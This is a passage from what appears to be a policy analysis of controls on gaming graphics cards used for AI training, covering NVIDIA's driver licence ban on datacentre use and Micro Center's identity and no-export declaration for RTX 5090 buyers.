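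This works if one company sees the whole run. It works less well on marketplaces where owners of gaming cards rent them out individually, because each owner sees only a small part of the job. The marketplace sees more, so it would be the sensible place for a check, but it could still miss a customer who also uses other suppliers.

### NVIDIA's driver licence

NVIDIA has had its own rule against gaming cards in datacentres since late 2017. The licence for GeForce software, which includes the drivers for its gaming cards, doesn't permit datacentre deployment, except for blockchain processing. Because the licence is a private contract, a company that ignores it may breach NVIDIA's terms but doesn't break an export law by doing so, and the US government can't enforce it.

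The restriction covers all gaming cards, including those that 3A090 leaves out, so on paper it would prohibit the 10,000 RTX 5080s that the remote-access rule misses. When NVIDIA introduced the restriction, it told the press that it didn't intend to prevent research uses that don't operate at datacentre scale. The restriction presumably allows a server cupboard in a university but not a hall with 10,000 cards. The licence doesn't define a datacentre or set a number of cards, so cases in between are unclear.

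Large, visible companies seem to respect it. The biggest US cloud companies rent out cards like the L4, not GeForce cards. Smaller suppliers seem to respect it less, since many of the gaming cards in the Pluralis-8B run were probably in servers, and researchers can quote an hourly rental price for such cards.

NVIDIA could find some breaches by reading rental companies' advertisements, but it has little commercial reason to act on them when export rules prevent it from selling the customer anything better. A government could strengthen the restriction by offering easier export terms for gaming cards only if NVIDIA enforces it. That would turn a pricing policy into a security measure, and researchers who rely on cheap hardware would have good reason to object.

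### The declaration at Micro Center

In October 2026, the month of the arrest in the California smuggling case, the US retailer Micro Center was reported to be asking buyers of the RTX 5090 for identification and a declaration that they won't export the card.

Exporting an RTX 5090 to China without clearance is illegal whether or not the buyer signs anything. The identity check is company policy. US export rules don't require a shop to identify someone who buys a graphics card for use at home. But they do prohibit a seller from making a sale that it knows will lead to an illegal export, so a signed declaration helps the shop show that it asked. It could also help a prosecutor show that the buyer knew the rules.

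Most buyers spend a few minutes on the check and give up some privacy, though it could be a nuisance for a foreign student who plans to take a PC home. It probably deters people who would have carried a card or two abroad without thinking about the law. It can't deter someone who is prepared to lie, and nobody checks where the card goes after it leaves the shop. If US officials later find the card in a seized shipment, they can trace it to the buyer only if the shop recorded the serial number with the buyer's name.

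The declaration also does not cover quantity. A US company that buys 15,300 RTX 5090s and trains a model in Texas can sign every form truthfully. To detect buyers who accumulate cards, shops would need to limit or record purchases per buyer and share the records, since each chain sees only its own sales. With a limit of five cards a year, that company would need more than 3,000 separate buyers, or it would have to explain its order through a business account. A visual-effects studio that wants 50 cards would also have to explain its order, which seems a tolerable burden if the form is short. But a limit at US shops would not cover cards that distributors sell in bulk in other countries, and NVIDIA's board partners make most of the cards abroad.
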